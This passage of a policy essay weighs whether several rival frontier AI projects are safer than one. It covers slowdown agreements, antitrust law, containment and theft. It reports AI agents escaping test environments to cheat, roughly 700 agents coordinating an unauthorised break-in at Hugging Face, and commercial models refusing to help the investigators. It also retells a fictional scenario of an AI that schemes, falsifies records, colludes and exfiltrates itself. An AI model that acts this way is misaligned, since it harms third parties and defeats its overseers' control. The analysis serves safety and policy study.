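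Trout adds that a serious accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, just as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the reputation of nuclear power. That gives every developer a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but each would prefer that the others pay for it. Safety research has the same problem. If one of five companies pays for a better way to detect deception in AI and publishes it, the other four can use it for free and spend the money they save on moving faster. If the company keeps the method to itself, it may gain customers, but the other four will keep training AI without the method.

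## Can rival projects agree to slow down?

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of Anthropic urged the whole AI industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026). Leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him the same day. Any of them could have slowed his own company alone, but a project that does so loses ground to its rivals and removes only part of the danger. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the rest.

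A country with one frontier AI project can slow development by giving orders to one organisation. If there are several, either the projects must restrain one another or the government must be able to restrain them all. Otherwise the projects will race each other, as critics of having several fear.

### What one project can achieve alone

In Gan's main scenario, a common rule on speed cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Suppose only one of the three projects adopts the slow pace, cutting capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%. Its two rivals then cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Milder restraint does slightly better in proportion, achieving 30% of the common rule's gain at a research share of 10%.

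| Research share of the restrained project | Rivals' research share | Risk if one project restrains itself | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down because, when one competitor has almost no chance of winning the market, each of the others has better odds and so more to lose in a catastrophe. This effect weakens as the number of projects, N, grows. When one project slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize for market leadership is more than N(N − 2) times what a project is worth without it. That threshold is 0 for two projects, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. Gan's prize is three times what a project is worth without market leadership, so one of two projects could slow its rival by slowing down slightly first, but one of five would encourage the other four to speed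 up if they had any computing power left to move into research.

A simple pledge by all three projects wouldn't hold either. Once they had slowed down, another month of delay would reduce the danger by only about a thirtieth of the amount a project deciding for itself would need to justify waiting, so each would start to speed up again. Even a binding rule would have to be strict to achieve much, because one that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year would still leave the risk at 47%.

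### Promises that depend on other promises

In Gan's model, each project chooses its pace once and never reacts to the others. Real companies can react, so each can promise to hold back for as long as the others do. Economists study such promises with repeated games, and the textbook example is firms competing on price.

Suppose N equal firms sell the same product and together earn 100 a year as long as they all keep their prices high. Each gets 100/N. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one year, after which they cut their prices too and nobody makes a profit again. Let δ be the value a firm puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping the price high is worth 100/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …), or 100/(N(1 − δ)), and undercutting is worth 100. Restraint therefore holds only if

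δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, three need 0.67, four need 0.75 and five need 0.8. The threshold rises because a firm that cheats doubles its profit for a year when there are two firms but multiplies it by five when there are five, and each of the five has a smaller regular income to lose.

The "year" here is the time the other firms take to notice cheating and respond. If firms value profit a year away at 0.8 of today's, five of them can just sustain high prices when noticing and responding takes a year. If it takes two years, δ is 0.8², or 0.64, and only two firms can. If it takes a month, δ is about 0.98, and even fifty firms could.

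A chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose three AI companies value next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will have won for good by then. Their discount factor δ is then 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, slightly too low to sustain an agreement. An agreement could therefore break down late in a takeoff, when the AI is most dangerous.

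The analogy to AI fails in several ways. Rivals can match a price cut the next day, but a project that has secretly raced for six months keeps what it learned, and may use its better AI to pull further ahead. If its lead becomes decisive, there is no later round in which to punish it. Training runs, unlike prices, are also not public. On the other hand, no AI company could take the whole market at once, because many customers are slow to switch. The biggest difference is that a company that breaks an agreement on AI may cause a deadly catastrophe that destroys its own business too, whereas a price war is good for customers. The condition is a good reason to expect agreements to become harder as the number of projects grows, but 0.8 is not an estimate of what five AI companies would need.

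### When a shared danger makes rivals hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds the shared danger to the game. Two firms each choose a speed of development, from a standstill to full speed, and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

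A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms may race, with both always developing at full speed. Or they may pace, with the leader at some point waiting for its rival to catch up and both then advancing exactly as fast as the safety threshold. The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, which is roughly the annual risk of disaster that racing creates.

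Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 20% a year, β is 15% and g is one half. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 2.5 percentage points a year. When the effective hazard is below 2.5% a year, the extra profit is worth the risk to them, and racing is the only equilibrium. When it is above (1 − g)α, or 10% a year, pacing is the only equilibrium. Even a leader whose rival never slows down then gains by holding back for a while, because the danger comes from the leader's AI.

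Between 2.5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead waits for a rival that never stops racing and ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

The width of this middle range is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage each firm's progress does to the other. Fierce rivals can be stuck in a race that would end if each expected the other to slow down. Public statements like those of 12 September could therefore have some effect without being binding, if the companies believed one another.

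Pacing also helps keep several projects at the frontier, since the leader lets the follower catch up. But it has to start before safety falls far behind. After that, the leader would give up so much by waiting that it prefers to race and keep its lead. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

The model has only two firms, and neither can use its lead to overpower the other. The thresholds also depend on how fast better AI raises profits. AI companies' revenues have been growing far faster than 20% a year, so the risk that would make them hold back may be much higher than 10%. Their owners might hold back sooner if they counted the harm to everyone else, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out.

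### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new AI stays hidden until it is deployed, a fixed time after it is developed. A firm can now stop pacing and race unnoticed. With g at one half, a year of hidden racing gives it a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but it never catches up because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

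A high enough hazard sustains pacing no matter how long hidden progress goes undetected. An intermediate hazard sustains it only if hidden progress is detected soon enough, and a low hazard can't sustain it at all. In the invented example, with profits discounted at 8% a year, a constant hazard of 3% a year sustains pacing only if hidden progress is detected within about 14 months. At 2.7%, the limit is less than six months.

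If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped releasing its strongest models, as staff at both are discussing, the public might be safer. But if rivals couldn't see those models either, a mutual slowdown would be harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to track their internal progress, which could reassure rivals without giving customers access to the models.

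Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every project publishes its capability findings immediately. No project could then get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster, and each project's research would raise the danger from everyone's AI, including its own. In the model, the projects slow to the coordinated pace without any rule on speed. In practice, publication involves delays, companies would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read the rest. Few companies would voluntarily give up their main advantage.

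### From an essay to the White House Accord

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to slow automated AI research. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, then argued for slowing down. He wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so he was not asking for a halt. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts his warning that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

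On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the accord as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, set up a team to check that its internal controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

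The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan concludes from the model that the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each project still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could still make AI safer by improving safety work. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% after the projects responded by speeding up.

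The Accord at least has deadlines now. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. Auditors with good access could also learn how advanced the hidden models are. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find, and rivals that never see the findings have no more reason to trust a slowdown than before.

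### Would an agreement be legal?

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the exchange of 12 September was an illegal agreement to make AI progress more slowly than it would have under competition, and that this agreement lowers the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

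The harm to subscribers is less obvious than the complaint suggests. In Gan's scenario, a common rule would raise the share of computing power that serves customers from 45% to about 95%. Subscribers might get more use out of each model but wait longer for the next one. Gan doesn't claim they would be better off overall.

Such an agreement carries a real legal risk, however. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to restrict output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) applies this law to four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when a model fails tests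 for dangerous capabilities.

| Version | What a developer does | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure | Low, since it has agreed nothing with its rivals |
| Pausing agreement | Signs a contract with its rivals to pause after failed tests | Considerable, since a court may see a plain restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Promises an outside auditor to pause when its own or a rival's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help its defence |
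| Legal requirement | Pauses because a law or regulation says it must | None |

In the repeated game, a company's promise to slow down holds because it depends on what rivals do, but a court would recognise such a conditional promise as an agreement. Pacing of the kind Fudenberg and Koh describe may avoid this legal problem, because each firm only watches the other and responds. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as a violation in itself. It is hard to start, though, because rivals who each expect the other to race would normally need to talk first.

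Amodei anticipated the problem in the September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, and to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for them. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might not reassure a cautious company, because state attorneys general and private customers can also bring antitrust cases.

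A law requiring everyone to slow down would avoid both the antitrust risk and the need for trust. In November, Amodei (2026) moved towards such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. The Accord's signatories also allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps", but Gan points out that codifying those particular steps would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

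### What would the companies measure?

Any limit needs a measure that rivals trust. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

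They suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts each next word of an unfamiliar text. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that a company can calculate for an unreleased model.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at finding flaws in software without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its AI became much more dangerous.

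Kaplan's objection is serious, because a lead that the yardstick doesn't measure is effectively hidden. But by publishing the figures, he took a small step towards the openness that pacing requires. The two companies were now arguing over how to measure a limit, which is more than they had done in September, although neither had yet agreed to a limit.

### Do the leaders want to protect themselves?

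Critics suspect the companies want to protect their position as well as the public. Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings about government intervention from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz.

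A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Whether a slowdown entrenches the leader depends largely on what it limits. Suppose one project is three months ahead and a rule halves everyone's speed. The runner-up then needs six months to reach the point where the leader is today, so the lead doubles in calendar time. If the rule instead sets a ceiling on capability, the leader has to stop there and the runner-up can catch up in three months. A ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman proposed would therefore do more for pluralism than an equal cut in speed, at least among companies that can afford the required safeguards. For a new developer, the cost of those safeguards could be the moat that Trent describes.

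The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could also make the leaders more willing to keep quiet about one another's misconduct. It would be harder for them to do so if an independent auditor or a government official attended.

The Accord also covers only American companies. In early December, Moonshot was about three months behind the leading American companies. If they stopped at a ceiling and Moonshot kept up its pace, it could reach their public models by the spring. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between America and China too, but no court or regulator could enforce a pause on both. Some proposals, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, would rely instead on each country's ability to sabotage the other's data centres.

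## Do more projects mean more chances of losing control of an AI or having it stolen?

Even if rival projects agreed to slow down, each would still be training AI that might turn out misaligned, and each would have a model worth stealing. Critics of pluralism conclude that fewer projects would be safer. Its defenders answer that an aligned AI at one company could help contain a misaligned one at another. If both sides assume that each project has a one-in-five chance of failing, their estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of about sixty.

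### Two ways to add up the same risk

Suppose each project has a 20% chance of producing, at some point during takeoff, a powerful AI that works against the people in charge of it. If one such AI is enough to cause disaster, the risk with one project is 20%. With three projects, disaster is avoided only if none of them produces such an AI, so the risk rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the projects fail independently.

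Now suppose that a sound AI can always contain an unsound one. Disaster happens only if all three projects fail, and the risk is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

But the projects are not independent in this sense. They train AI by similar methods and hire one another's staff, so a mistake that causes one to fail may cause them all to fail. The table assumes that the three projects have the same outcome in some fraction of cases. In 20% of those cases all three fail, and in the rest all three succeed.

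| How often the three projects share one fate | Risk if one failure is enough | Risk if all three must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 0.8% |
| Half the time | 34% | 10% |
| 90% of the time | 23% | 18% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

The projects seem to fail in similar ways. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. This is too little evidence to choose a row of the table, but it makes the top row hard to believe.

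Racing can also raise each project's 20% risk. If three hurried projects each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails would be 66%, and the chance that all three fail would be 2.7%. Even if harm requires all three to fail, racing can cancel the advantage of having three. Suppose the projects all fail or all succeed together half the time, and fail independently otherwise. Racing would then only have to raise each project's risk to about 36% to make three projects as dangerous as one unhurried project at 20%.

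Sound AI would probably contain unsound AI some of the time, which puts the true risk between the two columns. If three independent projects each have a 20% chance of producing unsound AI, there is a 48% chance of a mixture of sound and unsound AI, and a 0.8% chance that all three are unsound. The total risk is therefore 0.8% plus 48% multiplied by the chance that containment fails. This equals the 20% risk from a single project when containment fails 40% of the time, so three projects are safer than one if containment works more than 60% of the time.

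For two projects to be no riskier than one, containment must work 50% of the time, and for five it must work 70% of the time. These thresholds don't change if the projects might all fail or all succeed together, because three projects that always do so are exactly as risky as one. Racing raises the thresholds by making each project riskier. If it gives each of three independent projects a 30% risk, when a single project would have 20%, containment must work 73% of the time.

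A co-author of Forethought's 2024 note, who had become more worried about racing, later wrote in the online discussion of it that two projects are probably better than either one or six. Even without racing, the thresholds are a reason against having many projects, because containment must be more reliable with each one added.

### Can a sound AI contain an unsound one?

A reader who replied to the note compared building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn of good and bad ones. More projects mean more draws, and the reader thought one bad draw could be enough because attack is easier than defence. The reader argued that people die easily, that threats against a few officials might be enough to gain control, and that a pandemic is easier to start than to stop. A sound AI that arrives three months before an unsound one may not have changed the world enough by then to matter. The reader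 accepted that some defences would work, such as controlling who may use large numbers of AI chips, but considered most of them a form of centralisation.

The Forethought co-author replied that every project is also an attempt to solve the problem. The co-author thought it was better to have five projects, two of which had learned to make AI safe, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of learning how. A successful project could share its method or use its AI to examine the other projects' AIs. The reader thought there was a 75% chance that a shared solution would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets with competitors.

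The risk depends heavily on the kind of attack. If an unsound AI exploits a software flaw, a defender with comparable AI can look for the same flaw and fix it everywhere within days. If it releases a virus, the defender has to develop and manufacture a vaccine and persuade people to take it while the virus spreads. The same three projects could therefore face something like the risk in the right-hand column of the table for hacking and the left-hand column for biological weapons.

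In the one large real case so far, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) put the number of agents at roughly 700. According to Fortune (2026), they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

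Hugging Face then defended itself with AI from other developers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and staff first tried to analyse it with leading commercial models. Those models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which they ran on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They found that the intruders had reached some internal data and several passwords or similar credentials, but had not tampered with the models that Hugging Face hosts for the public.

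This is a modest point in favour of containment, since one developer's AI helped to clean up after another's. It also shows how much can go wrong with containment. The defence began only after the break-in, and the best models on the market were no help as sold. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI disclosed five days later that the AI was its own. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, so they were not trying to seize power.

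The Forethought co-author expected one good project to be able to make up for a bad one "by a large margin" at current capabilities and for the next few years, but said this could easily reverse once superhuman AI can design weapons that end the world. The Hugging Face case fits the near-term forecast. Nobody has evidence about the later reversal. Containment would have to work much faster by then, because an escaped AI with enough computing power could improve a great deal in the two weeks that a defence might take to organise.

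### Would AIs from different companies work together?

Containment also assumes that the AI we rely on for it is on our side. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation, expects every country's military to eventually rely on AI for protection against other countries' AI. Developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, which could give the systems similar reasons to escape human control. Cotra argues that if the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

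They do so in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which one American company is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the same publisher, the AI Futures Project, explores what would change if the race were closer. In it, two American competitors are only a month behind the leader, OpenBrain.

OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, secretly works against its makers. It expects them to notice, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese AI is also misaligned, and it allies with the copy instead of reporting it. The two systems intertwine so closely that neither can betray the other.

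In America a whistleblower reveals the doubts about Agent-4, and the president orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, which leaves the human experts unsure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. The Chinese developer then decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4 too, but before it has finished, Agent-4 smuggles itself out to computers around the world and soon offers its services to dozens of governments. According to a reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the eventual settlement is a treaty that lets the Chinese AI use up to half of the resources of space and Agent-4 up to a quarter, and leaves the rest to people.

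The story is invented, so it is not evidence that these events are likely. It is more useful for showing the different ways rivals matter. Elara-3 provided evidence against Agent-4, and because it existed, the president could shut Agent-4 down without leaving America with no advanced AI. Agent-4's ally was Chinese, so merging the American companies would have removed Elara-3 but left the ally in place.

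There is little real evidence about such alliances. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet as InfoQ noted, together they pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Their behaviour shows that AI agents can organise without instructions. But they were all OpenAI's agents, working on similar tasks, so it doesn't show that Claude would conspire with ChatGPT. An AI invited into a conspiracy could also expose it, and people could promise to reward it for doing so.

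Cooperation between unsound AIs would make disaster more likely, but containment would still help. Suppose that a lone unsound AI always loses to two sound ones, but that two unsound AIs always cooperate and defeat the third. If each of three independent projects has a 20% chance of producing an unsound AI, the chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. That is thirteen times the 0.8% chance that all three do, but about half the 20% risk from a single project.

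### Is it better for projects to be alike or different?

Different designs can make a bad AI easier to recognise. In the AI Futures Project's story, two of the three American companies let their models reason in a code that people can't read. The third, which makes Elara-3, at first keeps its model's reasoning in ordinary text because its staff find misbehaviour easier to catch that way. If every company used the unreadable code, there would be no readable model to compare with the others.

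Variety also has a drawback, because it moves the projects towards the top row of the table. If one failure is enough for disaster, three projects that use different methods carry more overall risk than three that use the same one. Anyone who doubts that containment works should therefore want all projects to copy the safest known method, even if they would all share its flaws. For example, suppose that a common method cut each project's risk from 20% to 12% but meant that if one failed, all three would. The overall risk would be 12% whichever column of the table is right. That is far lower than the 49% risk from independent projects if one failure is enough for disaster, but far higher than the 0.8% risk if all three must fail.

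Companies could share the training methods that work but build their monitoring systems separately. If the shared methods had a flaw, some of the monitoring systems might still detect it.

### The most optimistic project decides for everyone

Projects can also endanger everyone through an honest mistake of judgement. Suppose three projects are each considering whether to let AI run their research without a human approving any steps. The benefits minus the harms would come to −10 on some scale, though nobody can know this yet. The projects' estimates are −21, −12 and +3. The average is exactly right, but the third project goes ahead because its estimate is positive, and the consequences also affect the other two.

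Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can act alone, the act affects everyone, and each member relies on their own estimate of its value. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, the act's true value is −1 and the errors in members' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that someone wrongly goes ahead is then 16% with one member, 29% with two, about 50% with four, and 58% with five.

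Everyone in this model wants what is best for all, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Real AI companies also expect to profit from going ahead, which should make the problem worse. The curse works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, as a slowdown might, because the project with the lowest opinion of the plan can block it.

The reader who described the urn also distinguished the curse from the risk of drawing a bad ball. The curse comes from disagreement, so projects can reduce it by sharing what they know, but the risk from extra draws would remain even if they agreed about everything.

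Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The projects could vote, and in the example above the majority would say no. Or each project could assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and demand a higher estimate before acting. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, would work nearly as well, because only one person's errors would then count. Merging all the projects would have a similar effect, but so would a law requiring one regulator's approval for the most dangerous steps, and the law would leave the projects independent. However, the regulator's own bias would matter more, because nobody could act against its decision.

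The curse also has a useful side. Daniel Ellsberg acted alone when he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of the colleagues who had access to them would presumably have voted against it. A developer that exposed a rival's plot might likewise be acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not clear whether more conformity would have made history go better, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its reply to them on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who did harm. The historical record is also most reassuring about mistakes that the world could survive and correct, whereas a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back.

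### Is one project harder to steal from than three?

For theft, the left-hand column of the table is usually the better guide, because a thief needs only one model. Once somebody has copied one of three models, good security around the other two doesn't help. The thief can then remove the safeguards the developer built into the stolen model.

Forethought finds it unclear whether merging America's AI projects would make theft less likely. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for security than any one of several companies, and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target. The merger might persuade China that AI was worth an all-out effort to steal, and the attacks might start before the new project had finished building its defences.

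A single project could also give thieves more ways in than several smaller ones if it grew large enough. In the discussion of the note, a co-author compared three companies of 100 employees each with a national project that had grown to 1,000. Spies targeting the national project would have fewer organisations to study but more than three times as many people to bribe.

Several readers were unconvinced. One argued that thieves will target the weakest of several companies, so the weakest company's security matters more than the average. Another reader illustrated this with invented numbers, in which attackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. If there are three projects, the attackers have to divide their efforts, and their chance against each falls to 33%. They still have a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of stealing from at least one. For three projects to be as safe as one, the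 attackers' chance against each would have to be about 21%.

Another objection is that projects should be compared at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. A merged project might reach a given level sooner, and on that date thieves would want its model more than a weaker company's. At the same level of capability, thieves would want either model about equally, and the merged project would guard its model better. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't answer the worry that the merger itself would alarm the Chinese government and make it try harder to steal the model.

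The co-author's main answer was that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be. They expected that the American government could protect two to five projects at the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth, which is meant to stop the most capable states. If that is right, the number of projects matters much less than whether the government insists on such protection for all of them. But Forethought notes that officials might struggle to check whether companies were meeting the standard.

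Forethought also thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. A criminal gang that could rob a careless company might have no chance against a fortified national laboratory, but China has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. Merging therefore helps more if the main fear is that terrorists or criminals will get dangerous AI than if it is that China will catch up.

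Misalignment can also lead to theft. Developers increasingly use AI to protect their own computers, and in the AI Futures Project's story, hackers succeed because Agent-4, which does much of OpenBrain's security work, lets them in. If that happened, the models most likely to be stolen would also be the most dangerous ones for a project to lose.

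## Can several projects stay level once AI does AI research?

Anyone who steals the leading project's model catches up immediately. Critics of pluralism expect that, without theft, leads will grow once AI does most AI research, so projects that began almost level will soon no longer be. Whether they are right depends mainly on how strongly better AI speeds up further research and how much trailing projects can still copy.

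### Three months behind

At today's pace, a three-month lag is a modest handicap. If the length of the tasks that AI can finish doubles every six months, a project three months ahead has AI that can finish tasks 1.4 times as long as its rival's AI can. If AI made research ten times faster at both projects, three months would bring as much progress as 30 months do now. Task length would double five times in that period, so the leader's AI could finish tasks 32 times as long.

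Ajeya Cotra thinks that if one company is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers, there is a good chance it would soon have vastly more powerful AI than anyone else. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that we might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

A sudden tenfold jump is a simplification. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, progress speeds up gradually. Gan tracks capability with an index that rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. The index takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only three more to reach 1, so a follower three months behind is at about 0.5 when the leader finishes. The table, calculated from Gan's formulas, gives the result for other lags.

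| Follower's lag | Follower's position when the leader finishes |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% of the way |
| 3 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 29% |
| 12 months | 10% |

The gap looks harmless for most of the takeoff. Three months in, a three-month lead is worth only 4% of the index's total rise, and after a year it is still worth only 12%. Gan assumed the shape of this curve instead of measuring it, and "halfway" on the index doesn't correspond to any particular skill. But in any takeoff that speeds up towards its end, a three-month lead becomes a much wider gap near the end.

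The table also assumes that both projects have equal computing power. In Gan's model, a project with less falls behind even if it starts level with the leader. With half the leader's computing power for research, it needs 22 months for the climb and is 44% of the way up when the leader finishes. That is slightly worse than starting three months late with equal computing power. With a tenth, it needs 33 months and is only 15% of the way up when the leader finishes.

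### When does progress feed on itself?

Making many more chips takes years of investment, but better software can get more out of existing ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new hardware once AI does all AI research.

It starts with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. Each further doubling takes more papers because improvements get harder to find. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the second takes only three papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating. On paper, the number of AI researchers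 would become infinite after eight months, but in reality some physical limit would stop the growth first.

The general condition uses one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since there are now twice as many AI researchers to supply it, the doubling takes

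2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if r is below 1, each is slower. Suppose that the first doubling takes a month. With an r of 3, the next ones take 19, 12 and about 8 days. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days.

The same condition determines whether a gap between two identical projects widens. Suppose both grow as in the accelerating version of the toy example, but one starts a month after the other and neither learns from the other. After four months, the leader has 4 AI researchers and the follower has 2. After seven months, the leader has 128 and the follower has 16. In the version that fizzles, the follower is never more than one doubling behind, and it is level with the leader for a growing share of the time.

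*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters believe that once AI research is automated, a gap between projects "could only grow over time". That follows if r is above 1 but not if it is below. Even with r below 1, a lead could be dangerous for a while. If r were 0.7, a leader that automated its research three months before its rival would have doubled its software twice by the time the rival automated its own.

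Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought collected several that Epoch AI made by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. They range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. The estimate for image recognition, which Forethought considers more relevant to frontier AI, is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4.

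These figures leave out new abilities and some ways of improving a model after its main training, so Forethought raised its own guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing, and the extra experiments they could run may explain some of those gains. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticises this line of work for weak data and badly specified models. It too finds suggestive evidence of increasing returns, but calls that evidence highly uncertain.

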